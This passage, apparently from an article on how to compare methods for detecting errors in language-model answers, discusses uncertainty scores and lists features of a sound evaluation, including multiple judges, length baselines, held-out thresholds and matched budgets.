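Nobody can tell from the existing results how well these methods would find the remaining errors. Sampling methods will depend heavily on whether the leading models' mistakes still vary from one answer to the next. Uncertainty scores may still help, because Anthropic found a surprising number of cases in which Claude Opus 5 confidently stated an answer it was unsure of. Repeated answers might reveal this doubt even when the wording does not, but this needs testing.

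### What a sound comparison needs

A comparison that avoids most of these problems would have the following features:

- The model under test writes its own answers, under the conditions in which people will use it. If it normally reasons first or searches the web, it does so in the test.
- Several judges grade each answer, and people check a random sample. If people disagree with 10 of 200 labels, the true rate of disagreement is probably between 3% and 9%. Refusals form a separate category.
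- The baselines include answer length and a classifier that reads only the text. The researchers also report AUROC among answers of similar length. In the example with 50 short and 50 long answers, this would return the AUROC of length to 0.5.
- The researchers fix the threshold, the layer and the direction of each score on separate data. They then test on at least one unfamiliar set of questions.
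- Short answers, whole long answers and individual entities have separate results. Each comes with the error rate, the precision and recall at the chosen threshold, and a margin of error.
- Every method has the same budget for extra samples, searches and labels, or the comparison states what each one costs. A probe that needs 20,000 labelled answers and a score that needs none are otherwise hard to compare.
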